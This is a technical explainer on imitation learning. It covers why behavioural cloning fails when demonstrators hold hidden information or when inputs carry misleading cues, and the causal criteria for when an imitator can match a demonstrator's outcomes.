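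Now suppose the demonstrator pulls the right arm only 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, with the same feedback as before. The ratio q / p is about 2.7, which is less than 3. The imitator eventually identifies the right arm and, like the demonstrator, pulls it 40% of the time. This makes it right twice as often as an imitator of the perfect demonstrator.

This agrees with the simulations by Swamy and colleagues, in which cloning worked over a wider range of feedback quality when the demonstrator made more mistakes. They explain this with density ratios, which compare a run's probability under the imitator with its probability under the demonstrator. A nearly perfect demonstrator almost never pulls a wrong arm ten times in a row, so the recordings contain few such runs, but an imitator that starts on the wrong arm may well produce one. A demonstrator that makes more mistakes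 produces runs more like the imitator's. If no run is much more common for the imitator than it was in the recordings, an imitator that predicts the demonstrator's actions accurately on the recordings will also do so in its own runs.

Vuorio and colleagues varied the demonstrator from perfectly accurate to entirely random, and the feedback from perfectly reliable to useless. The conditional policy matched the demonstrator only when the demonstrator's choices were more random than the feedback. The interventional policy performed about as well as the demonstrator throughout. Both policies did best in absolute terms when the demonstrator and the feedback were reliable, so noise in the demonstrator's choices helps only when the feedback is too weak to correct an early mistake.

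Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, also found that some noise can help, but for a different reason. They trained programs with full information to control simulated walking bodies, then trained imitators with less information to copy them. The imitators sometimes did better when the program they copied had been trained with extra random disturbances to its movements. The researchers link this to smoother behaviour, in which the program acts similarly in similar situations, so an imitator's performance suffers less when it mistakes one situation for another. The disturbances helped by changing what the program learned to do, whereas noise in the bandit helps by making each recorded action weaker evidence.

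### Why more data and larger models do not remove the bias

An imitator that learned the recordings perfectly would still have self-delusion. After one failed pull, the demonstrator in the bandit example repeats the same arm 26.7% of the time. A network that predicted the interventional policy's 13.8% would be wrong about the recordings, and training would push it towards 26.7%. More data and a larger network bring the imitator closer to the conditional policy, which is the one that has the error. Tests on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because the conditional policy also predicts those best.

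Vuorio and colleagues tested whether poor training explains this failure. They trained a recurrent network on runs of 100 pulls and generated new demonstrations for every training update, so the network could not run out of data or memorise a small set. The trained network closely matched the exact conditional policy. Both predicted the demonstrator's runs well, but did much worse than the demonstrator when they chose the arms themselves. The simulations by Swamy and colleagues also rule out poor training, because they used no trained network. Their agents calculated the weights exactly with Bayes' rule, and the one that counted its own actions as evidence still got stuck.

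The same thing happened in three more complex simulations by Vuorio and colleagues, again with unlimited demonstrations. In the first, a spacecraft had to land, but the controls for its left and right engines were swapped in some runs, and only the demonstrator knew which. In the second, a running robot had to match a target speed, and the imitator received only a noisy signal of whether it was too fast or too slow. In the third, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal whose location only the demonstrator knew exactly. Cloning with memory did much worse than the same method with access to the hidden state.

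Ignorance of the hidden state could explain part of that gap, but delusion seems to contribute too, because another imitator that also lacked the hidden state clearly beat cloning in all three tasks. That imitator learned to infer the state only from the effects of actions. The researchers deliberately made the tasks somewhat random so that the demonstrator's actions would be better evidence of the hidden state than their effects. The experiments show that the error can be large in tasks of this kind, but not how often it arises in practice. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a similar error in a model that learned to open a padlock from players who knew the code.

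In two simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, Swamy and colleagues also found that cloning did worse when the imitator received the last five steps as well as the current one. This result is harder to interpret because they used only 25 demonstrations, and a network with little data can misuse the earlier steps for other reasons.

Ortega and colleagues explain why the imitator cannot fix the problem by practising on the recordings, choosing its own actions and then reading off what happened next. If the imitator chooses arm 3 and the recording shows arm 1, the rest of the recording does not show what arm 3 would have done. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 does not help, because the demonstrator probably chose arm 3 for a reason. In the bandit example, arm 3 succeeds in 0.6 · ¾ + 0.4 · ¼ = 55% of the recordings that begin with it, but in only 0.2 · ¾ + 0.8 · ¼ =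 35% of runs when an uninformed agent pulls it.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem is not a shortage of data, since even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and observations would have the same flaw. The imitator needs something else, such as the demonstrator's corrections to the imitator's own runs, recordings long enough to reveal the hidden state, or assumptions about what that state could be.

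Recent work in robotics also suggests that scale alone does not fix cloning's problems. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated manipulation tasks in which programs provide the demonstrations, imitating human demonstrators' smooth, varied movements and occasional mistakes. The simulator generates demonstrations fast enough for a policy to train on a continuous stream of new ones. Even then, giving a policy its history could make it fit the data better but perform worse. In a separate experiment with fixed datasets, policies sometimes did slightly worse with more demonstrations from the same source, and making the model four times as large did not remove the effect. Neither result proves self-delusion, because the demonstrating programs may have had no information about the world that the policies lacked. But the results show that a better fit to demonstrations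 can go with worse behaviour for reasons other than a lack of data.

### When observations settle the matter

The error becomes negligible if observations reveal the hidden state. Ortega and colleagues note that in many tasks the agent's observations are rich enough to identify the task. If a driver turns left because a road is closed, and the camera shows the barrier, the imitator does not have to infer the closure from anyone's steering. Both formulas then put nearly all the weight on one hidden state, so the extra term for past actions changes almost nothing.

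Better feedback has the same effect in the bandit example. If feedback is right 95% of the time instead of 75%, the chance of pulling the same arm again after one failed pull falls from 26.7% to 13.7% for the conditional policy and from 13.8% to 10.6% for the interventional one. The ratio f / (1 − f) is now 19, far above the demonstrator's 6, so the conditional policy recovers from a wrong start.

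Song and colleagues define a more general measure, decodability error, as 1 minus the largest of the correct weights on the possible hidden states given the agent's history. If the history makes one state 98% likely, the error is 2%. They prove that, when total reward lies between 0 and 1, an imitator using the correct weights falls short of a demonstrator who knows the state by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. An imitator using other weights can lose more, and their limit on the extra loss grows with the distance between its weights and the correct ones on its own runs. Self-delusion can make that distance large.

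The result also distinguishes self-delusion from simply not knowing the state. In the walking experiments by Song and colleagues, copying an informed program worked about as well as trial-and-error learning when movements had predictable effects, but did worse by comparison as random disturbances grew. Most of the imitators learned from the program's advice on their own runs, which prevents self-delusion, so the remaining loss came mainly from not knowing the state. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) identifies the same difficulty. An imitator cannot copy an informed demonstrator well if the demonstrator acts very differently in states the imitator cannot tell apart.

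The timing of the observations matters as well as their quality. Vuorio and colleagues expect severe delusion when the hidden state always affects the demonstrator's behaviour but affects the world only in certain places. For example, a driver who has heard a forecast of ice may slow down for the whole journey, even though only a few shaded bends are icy. An imitator that happens to start fast then treats its own speed, mile after mile, as evidence that the road is clear, and it reaches the first icy bend before any observation can correct it.

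## Why do imitators copy past actions and other misleading cues?

An imitator can also go wrong when the recording contains everything the human acted on. A driver responds to only a few of the details in a camera frame, and an ordinary recording does not show which ones. The imitator may then rely on a detail that predicts the demonstrator's action but does not cause it, an error called causal confusion. To help identify the details that matter, some researchers also record where people look, as in *GABRIL* (2025).

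The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), compares two driving policies trained on the same recordings. One receives a view of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other has the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies fit the recordings well, but the one with the full view drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

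Braking turns on the light, so conditioning on the light and intervening on it give different probabilities of braking. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is high. But if a mechanic rewired the light to stay on, the driver would brake no more than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) is the driver's ordinary rate of braking.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that in causal confusion, the demonstrator's inputs are all observed, and the only unknown is which of them matter. In the cases of the horn and the ice forecast, by contrast, the data leave out the cause of the action.

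### How copying can look almost perfect

A misleading cue can predict actions nearly as well as their real cause does. In an invented recording of 100 steps, a pedestrian is in view from step 51 to step 70. The driver brakes during exactly those steps, and a dashboard light shows whether the brake was on at the previous step.

The rule "brake if a pedestrian is in view" predicts all 100 actions, and the rule "brake if the light is on" predicts 98. The second rule fails only at step 51, when the driver starts braking, and at step 71, when the driver stops braking. But a car that followed the second rule would never brake, because its light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

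The first rule fits better, so a learner with enough data and training should learn it. But it does better than the second rule on only two steps in a hundred, so a network that has already learned to copy the light would gain little by switching to it.

### The first experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward. The other three were the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Programs trained by trial and error provided the demonstrations.

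The researchers trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations. In the confounded version, the input also contained the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a small digit in the corner of the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no digit.

Every policy predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Policies that weren't given the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it either needed many more demonstrations to score as well or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other policy but played worse.

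They also cited earlier results from a realistic driving game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that did not, but it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). These results are weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because past positions contain useful information as well as clues to past actions, and the collision counts varied widely.

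### Searching for the real causes

A standard test for finding the real causes of an action from recordings fails in MountainCar. The test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous observation and action are known. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the misleading input carried 0.654. After accounting for the previous step, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have ruled out all three. The physics of the task determines the car's current position and speed from the previous step, so they add almost no information.

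De Haan and colleagues therefore let the imitator act. Any subset of the n inputs could be the causes, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. They trained one network to cover all of them by switching off a random selection of inputs at each training step and giving the network a list of those still on.

In each episode of the search, the imitator plays with one selection of inputs switched on, and the researchers record its total score. A linear regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the score, and later episodes favour the inputs that seem to raise it. The search has to estimate only one weight per input, even though there can be over a billion possible selections. This was the case in Pong, where the researchers first compressed each screen into 30 numbers. In a second version, the researchers ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree.

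In MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the real causes within tens of episodes and brought the score close to that of a clone without the misleading input. On Hopper, a rival method that also practised in the simulator needed about 1,500 episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a clone that received compressed screens without the digit, and in Enduro it recovered part of the lost score. When the researchers randomized the inputs that the search had rejected in Pong, the digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

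The search requires a score for each episode, but people often turn to imitation because they cannot define one. It also requires inputs that separate causes from misleading cues, which real tasks may not provide. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs so that each number combined all of them, the final score fell from −137 to −145. Because the search keeps the inputs that score best, it could also discard a harmless human habit that a faithful copy would keep.

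In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for a score by varying the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influenced the demonstrator. They applied it to two simple control tasks.

### Cars that stay stopped

Latching means repeating a past action because it predicts the next one in the data. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe an example from realistic simulated traffic. They trained a policy that received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stationary car, for example at a red light, is nearly always still stationary at the next step. The policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating,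 so it stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which they call the inertia problem.

The share of inertia failures grew with the amount of training data. A failure counted as inertia if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds when time ran out. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, the policy completed 90.7% of its trips after training on 10 hours of driving, but only 55.3% after 100 hours. The share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%.

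The decline occurred only in some conditions. In the training town the two versions did about equally well, and in the new town with familiar weather the 100-hour version did better (without traffic, 72.3% compared with 66.0%). All 100 hours came from a single town, and the researchers blame the decline on this lack of variety. In dense traffic, success also varied by up to 42% between training runs that differed only in random starting values and data order.

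The remedy was to train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encourages it to use visible signs of whether a car should be moving, such as free space or a traffic light, so it depends less on the speed reading. In the new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

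### Removing the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the misleading cue in many reported cases is the previous action. They expect copying when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the imitator can work out the previous action from its input. In driving, two successive camera frames often reveal that action because they show how the car has just moved.

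Researchers looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks. The clones received two successive sets of joint positions, but not the speeds and outside forces that the demonstrating programs received. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the demonstrator's runs and once on the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. On Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was one-eighth of that for the demonstrator. Clones that repeated themselves more tended to score worse, and some simulated running robots never took a first step.

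Their solution trains an encoder to summarize the observations and a second network to predict the next action from that summary. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the same summary, and training rewards the encoder when the adversary fails.

The previous and next actions are usually so similar that removing everything about the previous action from the summary would also remove much of the information needed to predict the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the next action, so the encoder is trained to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. Formally, the encoder maximises H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t), the uncertainty about the previous action given the summary e_t and the next action a_t. An information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information in the summary, discourages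 other unnecessary detail.

The table shows the average score for each method. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with adversary and bottleneck | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
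| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

A second observation helped in five of the six tasks even with plain cloning, so the useful information in it usually outweighed the harm from copying. Adding the adversary then recovered much of the remaining loss in several tasks. Accuracy on the recordings was a poor guide to performance. On Hopper, a version with only the adversary made about ten times the error of plain cloning when predicting the demonstrator's next action, but scored more than twice as high.

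Wen and colleagues also ran the search by de Haan and colleagues on the four tasks with few enough inputs. On all four, it scored below plain cloning with two observations, probably because it could not separate the inputs well. Wen and colleagues' own method brought no significant improvement when the inputs were images.

### Is the problem really about causes?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that imitators latch onto past actions, and trace reports of this to a 2006 study of steering. But they dispute that the imitator has failed to identify a cause. In the diagram that de Haan and colleagues use, the previous observation and action influence both the present observation and the next action. The recording includes the previous observation and action, so they are not unobserved confounders. Behavioural cloning would recover the demonstrator's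 policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent that policy.

They instead attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between training and use in how often each situation occurs. The imitator's own mistakes cause this shift. One wrong action leads to a situation that is rare in the recordings, where another mistake is more likely. Using the previous action as an input makes mistakes compound faster, because braking by mistake at one step becomes a reason to brake at the next.

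They distinguish three regimes. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the imitator's error rate on the recordings. Each step has a cost of at most 1. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the imitator and the demonstrator visit the same situation. A single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

| Regime | Can the model represent the demonstrator's policy? | Does the demonstrator visit every situation the imitator reaches? | Limit on the extra cost of cloning |
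|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required by the analysis | Falls to zero as ε does |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε |

For a task with 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1%, C = 5 and u = 1, the limit is 0.5 in the Goldilocks regime and 10 in the hard one. The limit is lower in the Goldilocks regime because the recordings show how to recover from mistakes. For example, a demonstrator who sometimes drifts towards the kerb also shows how to steer back. If the demonstrator never drifts, an imitator that does has no recovery to copy. Spencer and colleagues show that in the Goldilocks regime a simulator can replace further help from the demonstrator. Running the imitator in the simulator shows which situations it reaches, and retraining then gives more weight to similar recorded situations. In the hard regime, the imitator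 needs the demonstrator's advice on its own runs.

To support their argument, they repeated earlier tests of cloning with stronger optimisation and different types of model, using 25 demonstrations per task. In MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found confusion, a clone that received the previous action scored −105.4, slightly better than the −107.8 of a clone without it and close to the demonstrator's −99.6. But adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant. Scores varied so much between runs that these declines may be due to chance, but the results do not show that the problem had gone. They also did not test Atari games or tasks with missing observations.

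### What more data can repair

The objection is right about the brake light if the camera captures the pedestrian. At steps 51 and 71 of the invented recording, the pedestrian and the light suggest different actions, and the driver responds to the pedestrian. With enough recordings like this, an imitator would learn to use the pedestrian as its cue instead of the light.

Robot experiments from 2026 fit this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues trained policies with short and long histories on half, one and two times the usual amount of data. On fitting a nut over a peg and pushing a T-shaped block, a long history hurt performance when data were scarce, and the harm shrank as data increased. With the most data, the harm on the nut task was no longer statistically significant. On lifting a cube, a long history did no harm at any of the three amounts. One common network design also failed badly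 with long histories on several tasks where another did well on the same data, which suggests that some of the earlier evidence against long histories was due to poor network designs.

Even without the adversary, Wen and colleagues' bottleneck network beat plain cloning with two observations in five of six tasks. Spencer and colleagues cite this as a sign that a better model can solve much of the problem without treating the previous action specially.

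But the promise about unlimited data holds only if the data cover every situation, and often they don't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. When the researchers removed those cubes, a standard policy succeeded far less often. More demonstrations with the same six cubes would not show the robot what to do without them.

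Their system, Causal-ACT, adapts the search by de Haan and colleagues to a modern robot policy that predicts several actions at once. It switches image features on and off at random during training, then tries different selections of features and keeps the one that works best. They also prove that identifying the demonstrator's rule doesn't require the inputs to be independent of one another. The system did much better than the standard policy once the extra cubes were gone, and about as well as a policy trained on deliberately varied scenes. The test used one simulated task in which the misleading cue was a constant background, so it doesn't show whether the method would also stop a policy from copying its past actions.

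Reward models, like imitators, can pick up misleading cues. These models learn people's preferences from their choices between pairs of robot runs. *Causal Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which reward models relied on misleading cues in three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons.

Lack of coverage may also explain why Codevilla and colleagues' cars stopped more when trained on more driving from a single town. The program that demonstrated the driving had the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so some of its stops may also have had causes that the camera missed. The objection is harder to apply to Park and Levine's simulations, where a policy's history could do harm despite an endless supply of new demonstrations. But even endless demonstrations can include very few of the situations that a clumsy imitator gets into, if the demonstrators are skilled.

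### What more data cannot repair

Now suppose the driver in the invented recording sees the pedestrian through a side window, outside the camera's view. The pedestrian is then a world-linked hidden state, and the light becomes the best clue available. The driver brakes in 19 of the 20 steps when the light is on and in one of the 80 steps when it is off.

A clone that receives only the light and predicts perfectly will therefore brake with probability 95% when the light is on and 1.25% when it is off. Over a long drive it brakes 20% of the time, as often as the driver, and each stretch of braking lasts 20 steps on average. But its braking is unrelated to whether pedestrians are present. This is self-delusion, because the clone treats its own braking as evidence of a pedestrian. Further recordings would only make the estimates of the two percentages more precise.

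Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning performs poorly, even with unlimited data, if there are unobserved confounders. Their dispute with de Haan and colleagues is about whether the experiments had such confounders. Spencer and colleagues are largely right that they did not, because the experiments added a misleading input without hiding a real cause.

Research papers do not always distinguish the two problems. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) treats hidden confounders as a separate problem from the shift between training and use, which most work on imitation addresses. But Shao also writes that hidden confounders "causally confuse" the imitator, a phrase similar to the one others use for the brake light.

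Adding more varied demonstrations is a rough way to tell these problems apart. If the harm from a long history shrinks as demonstrations are added, as in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the likely causes are limited data and an unsuitable model. If the harm persists while predictions on new recordings keep improving, the demonstrator may have known something that the recording lacks, or the imitator may be reaching situations that no demonstration covers. Starting the imitator in some of those situations, with the demonstrator showing what to do, would help distinguish these last two explanations.

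### Too much reliance on the past, or too little?

Newer robot policies often have the opposite problem. Torne and colleagues used a version of the test for copying to compare two kinds of policy on three simulated tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, then divided its error on the demonstrator's runs by its error on the policy's runs. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the demonstrator's are.

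Regression policies, the older kind, output a single best estimate of the action, and their ratios were above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios 10 to 100 times lower than the demonstrator's. They may still have used the past, because a policy that draws a fresh random sample at each decision can switch between two good plans, which makes its actions hard to predict even if it has used its whole history.

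Stronger evidence comes from past-token prediction, which also trains a policy to predict its past actions. The more past actions a policy had to predict, the closer its ratio came to the demonstrator's and the more often it succeeded. In two simulated tasks that depended on memory, success rose from below 30% to nearly 100%. The gain came almost entirely from training the part of the network that generates actions, and training the image-processing part helped much less.

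The policy can use the same ability to check its plans while the robot is running. It generates several candidates, each with its own reconstruction of the past, and the robot follows the plan whose reconstruction best matches what it actually did. Choosing among five candidates raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

A retest by Agarwal and colleagues makes the explanation less certain. All their ordinary long-history policies already predicted past actions, yet many failed when data were scarce. In the original method, Torne and colleagues first trained the image-processing network on short histories and then kept it fixed to save memory and time. In the retest, keeping it fixed also improved success on most tasks, with or without past-token prediction, though not when the robot had to push a block to the centre and back.

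Agarwal and colleagues obtained equal or better results by training one policy on a mixture of short and long histories. With half the usual data, this policy succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best ordinary long-history policy. They suspect that long-history policies overfit small datasets and then drift into unfamiliar situations, and that short histories counteract this. They note that nobody has rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

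Regression policies have tended to repeat their past actions too much, while diffusion policies without special training have tended to repeat them too little. These measurements come from a few simulated tasks and may not apply to other policy designs.

Matching the demonstrator's consistency is also the wrong goal when the hidden state is linked to the world. If a driver keeps braking because of a pedestrian whom the camera does not capture, an equally persistent imitator will hold the brake for no reason and may fail to brake when someone is there. Torne and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the history of observations reveals everything relevant about the situation.

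## When can an imitator match the human despite seeing less?

An imitator can sometimes match a human who has a world-linked hidden state, because the recording may contain the same information in another form. The imitator can then use that information to get the human's results by a different method.

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. It needs a causal diagram of the task, a list of the inputs available to the imitator, and an outcome Y, such as whether the drive went well, which may be missing from the recordings. Y is imitable if the recorded frequencies determine a policy π such that

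P(Y | do(π)) = P(Y)

in every model that fits the diagram. The left side is the distribution of the outcome when the imitator acts, and the right side is its distribution when the demonstrator acts. A model adds exact rules and probabilities to the diagram's arrows, so one diagram fits infinitely many models. Because the equation has to hold in all of them, anyone who trusts the diagram can use the policy without knowing which model is true.

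### A single decision

For a task with one action A, Zhang and colleagues prove that Y is imitable if and only if the imitator's inputs include a set Z that passes a test, the π-backdoor criterion:

(A ⊥ Y | Z) in the diagram without the arrows that leave A.

The symbol ⊥ means that A and Y carry no information about each other, given Z. Deleting the arrows that leave A removes the action's effect on the outcome. Any association that remains must come through a "backdoor" path, such as one through a hidden fact that influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome, and Z has to block every such path.

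Conditioning on a variable blocks a path if the variable is a link in a chain of causes or a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. If two arrows on the path meet at the variable, the path starts out blocked and conditioning on the variable opens it. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the grass is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

When Z passes, the imitator can simply clone the demonstrator's action from Z and ignore its other inputs. Two sums show why:

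P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(a | z) · P(y | a, z)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) · π(a | z) · P(y | do(a), z)

Both sums run over all values of a and z. If Z blocks every backdoor path, the last factors are equal, so setting π(a | z) = P(a | z) makes the sums equal too. This doesn't require knowing the last factor, so the method works even when the outcome is not in the data.

Kumor and colleagues apply this to the driver and the horn. There may be one car in front (F), one behind (B) and one to the side (S), each with probability ½. In their artificial rule, the horn sounds if the number of cars is odd, and the driver acts, say by braking, when, and only when, it sounds. This is always the right choice, so the driver's success rate is 1. An imitator with cameras on all sides can count the cars and act when the number is odd, so it also succeeds every time. F, B and S together block every path from the horn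 to the outcome.

Without side cameras, the path from the driver's action through the horn and the side car to the outcome stays open. Whatever the imitator sees in front and behind, there is a car at the side half the time, so acting and not acting are each right half the time. For any policy,

P(Y = 1) = ½ · π(act | f, b) + ½ · π(do not act | f, b) = ½.

No choice of policy changes this, because the two probabilities always add up to 1.

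A private state creates no backdoor path, so it cannot make a task fail this test.

### When an extra input does harm

Giving the imitator every recorded input may not be safest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by simulating their highway example, in which a drone records the speed of the car in front but not its tail light, and the driver responds to both. A driver in the left lane also responds to the tail light, and the drone records that driver's braking. The weather, also unrecorded, affects both the left-lane driver's braking and the outcome.

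An imitator that used only the front car's speed reproduced the distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. When the imitator also used the left car's braking, the difference rose to 0.2937. The braking helps predict the driver's action, since both depend on the tail light. But it also contains information about the weather, so the imitator's speed varied with the weather in a way that the driver's did not.

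Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) show in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that picking the inputs for a single decision requires testing only one set, which contains every available input that directly or indirectly affects the action or the outcome. If that set fails, so do all the others. The left car's braking affects neither the driver nor the outcome, so this rule leaves it out.

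### Why checking one action at a time fails

When a task takes several actions, the imitator's later choices can depend on things its earlier choices were supposed to match. Kumor and colleagues show the problem with two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, which each land on 0 or 1. The demonstrator knows the first coin and chooses A₁ = U₁. A screen, which the recording includes, then shows Z = 1 if the coins differ and Z = 0 if they match. The demonstrator copies the screen, so A₂ = Z. The run succeeds if A₁ + A₂ + U₂ is even.

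The demonstrator always succeeds. If the coins match, A₂ is 0 and the other two terms are equal. If they differ, A₂ is 1 and the other two terms add up to 1. An imitator that doesn't know U₁ has to guess the first action. If it then copies the screen, it succeeds only when its guess equals U₁, which is half the time. Other policies do no better, because the imitator would need A₁ + A₂ to be odd exactly when U₂ is 1, and the screen gives no information about U₂ without knowledge of U₁.

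A standard criterion for estimating the effects of a sequence of actions does not detect this. It checks each action in turn and treats all later actions as set from outside. With the second action fixed, U₁ affects the outcome only through A₁, so a random first action would do as well as the demonstrator's, and the first action passes. The second action also passes, because the screen fully explains it. But the imitator chooses its second action based on the screen, which depends on U₁, so U₁ also affects the outcome through the second action. The first check excluded this path by holding the second action fixed.

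The sequential π-backdoor criterion, which Kumor and colleagues propose instead, includes the imitator's later policy in each check. Let Z_i be the inputs that the imitator uses for action A_i, all of which must be available before that action. For each action, redraw the diagram as G_i. In G_i, every later action A_j loses its original incoming arrows and gets arrows from Z_j instead. The chosen inputs pass if at least one of these conditions holds for every action:

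1. (A_i ⊥ Y | Z_i) in G_i without the arrows that leave A_i.
2. No chain of arrows in G_i leads from A_i to Y.

The first condition applies the single-decision test to the redrawn diagram. The second covers actions that no longer affect the outcome once the imitator has taken over the later actions. If the inputs pass, the imitator clones each action from that action's own set of inputs, Z_i, using P(A_i | Z_i).

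In the coin game, the imitator must use the screen to choose its second action, because a hidden coin links the screen to the outcome. The redrawn diagram for the first action then contains an open path from A₁ back to U₁ and on through the screen and A₂ to Y. To block this path, the imitator would have to see the screen before its first action, when the screen is not yet available.

### How a second action can repair the first

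This invented example has the same structure as one of the diagrams Kumor and colleagues analyse. A control room operator chooses which of two doors to unlock and tells a guard which one through an earpiece. The guard walks to that side of the hall and opens the nearest door. While the guard is walking, the operator unlocks the chosen door, and a green light comes on at its lock. The guard never looks at the light. The recording includes everything except the message, and a run succeeds if the door opens.

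An imitator without the earpiece cannot tell which way to walk, so it walks to the wrong side half the time. If it then opens the nearest door, as the guard did, it succeeds in only half its runs. But in the recordings the guard always opened the door with the green light. An imitator that learns to choose the door from the light alone will open that door every time, even if it has to cross the hall.

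The criterion finds this solution by working backwards from the last action:

- For the choice of door, the only backdoor path runs through the guard's position, the first action and the control room's decision to the lock and the outcome. Conditioning on the light blocks it.
- In the redrawn diagram, the choice of door depends on the light and no longer on the position. The first action affects only the position, which now leads nowhere, so it passes under the second condition.

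Choosing the door based on position would also pass the first of these steps. But the first action would then still affect the outcome, and the imitator would have to know about the unlocked door before setting off. Whether an earlier action is imitable can therefore depend on the inputs used for a later one.

The imitator has to use a cue that the guard ignored instead of the one the guard used. This is the reverse of the usual remedy for causal confusion, which is to find what really caused the demonstrator's actions and discard the rest. Giving the imitator both cues doesn't solve the problem either, because they always agree in the recordings and so the data don't show what to do when they conflict.

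If the light came on only after someone had tried a door, the repair would come too late and the task would not be imitable. Imitation would also fail if a hidden factor affected both the guard's position and the outcome, because the second action would then have to take the position into account, and the first mistake would carry over.

An imitator can also match the human's outcomes while behaving differently. The imitator opens the right door as reliably as the guard but crosses the hall twice in half its runs. If the number of crossings matters, Y has to include it. Kumor and colleagues note that the same criterion shows when an impostor could fool an observer who sees only Y.

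### Why the test is exact, and how to run it

The backward procedure also shows why the criterion is sufficient. If a clone that uses the chosen inputs takes the last action in place of the demonstrator, the distribution of Y stays the same, by the argument for single decisions. The imitator now controls the last action and the demonstrator controls the others. The same argument then applies to the last action the demonstrator still controls, and so on back to the first.

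Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is also necessary. They show that whenever no choice of inputs meets it, some model that fits the diagram makes it impossible for any imitator to match the demonstrator. These models work like the coin game. A hidden value affects the outcome both through the demonstrator's action and through something the imitator cannot see in time. The two effects cancel out when the demonstrator acts, but not when the imitator does.

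Trying every combination of inputs would take far too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The search algorithm, FindOx, runs in time polynomial in the size of the diagram. It works back from the outcome and collects variables that will stop mattering once the imitator controls the actions that follow them.

In the guard's hall, the algorithm starts with the choice of door, which the guard's position affects. The position affects nothing else, so the algorithm adds it to the collection and moves further back in the diagram. The first action affects only the position, so the algorithm adds that too. Only the control room's decision still connects the collection to the rest of the diagram. The green light in the recording shows that decision, so the light becomes the input for the second action. The task is imitable exactly when every action ends up in the collection.

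Kumor and colleagues compared four ways of choosing inputs on four small diagrams. For each diagram, they generated 10,000 random models, cloned the demonstrator with each choice of inputs, and measured the difference between the demonstrator's expected outcome and the imitator's. The table gives the average differences.

| Diagram | Sequential criterion | Each action tested alone | Demonstrator's own recorded cues | All recorded inputs |
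|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input is misleading | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| The imitator needs an input that the demonstrator did not use | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| The second action repairs the first | 0.04% | Reports "not imitable" | 0.27% | 0.26% |
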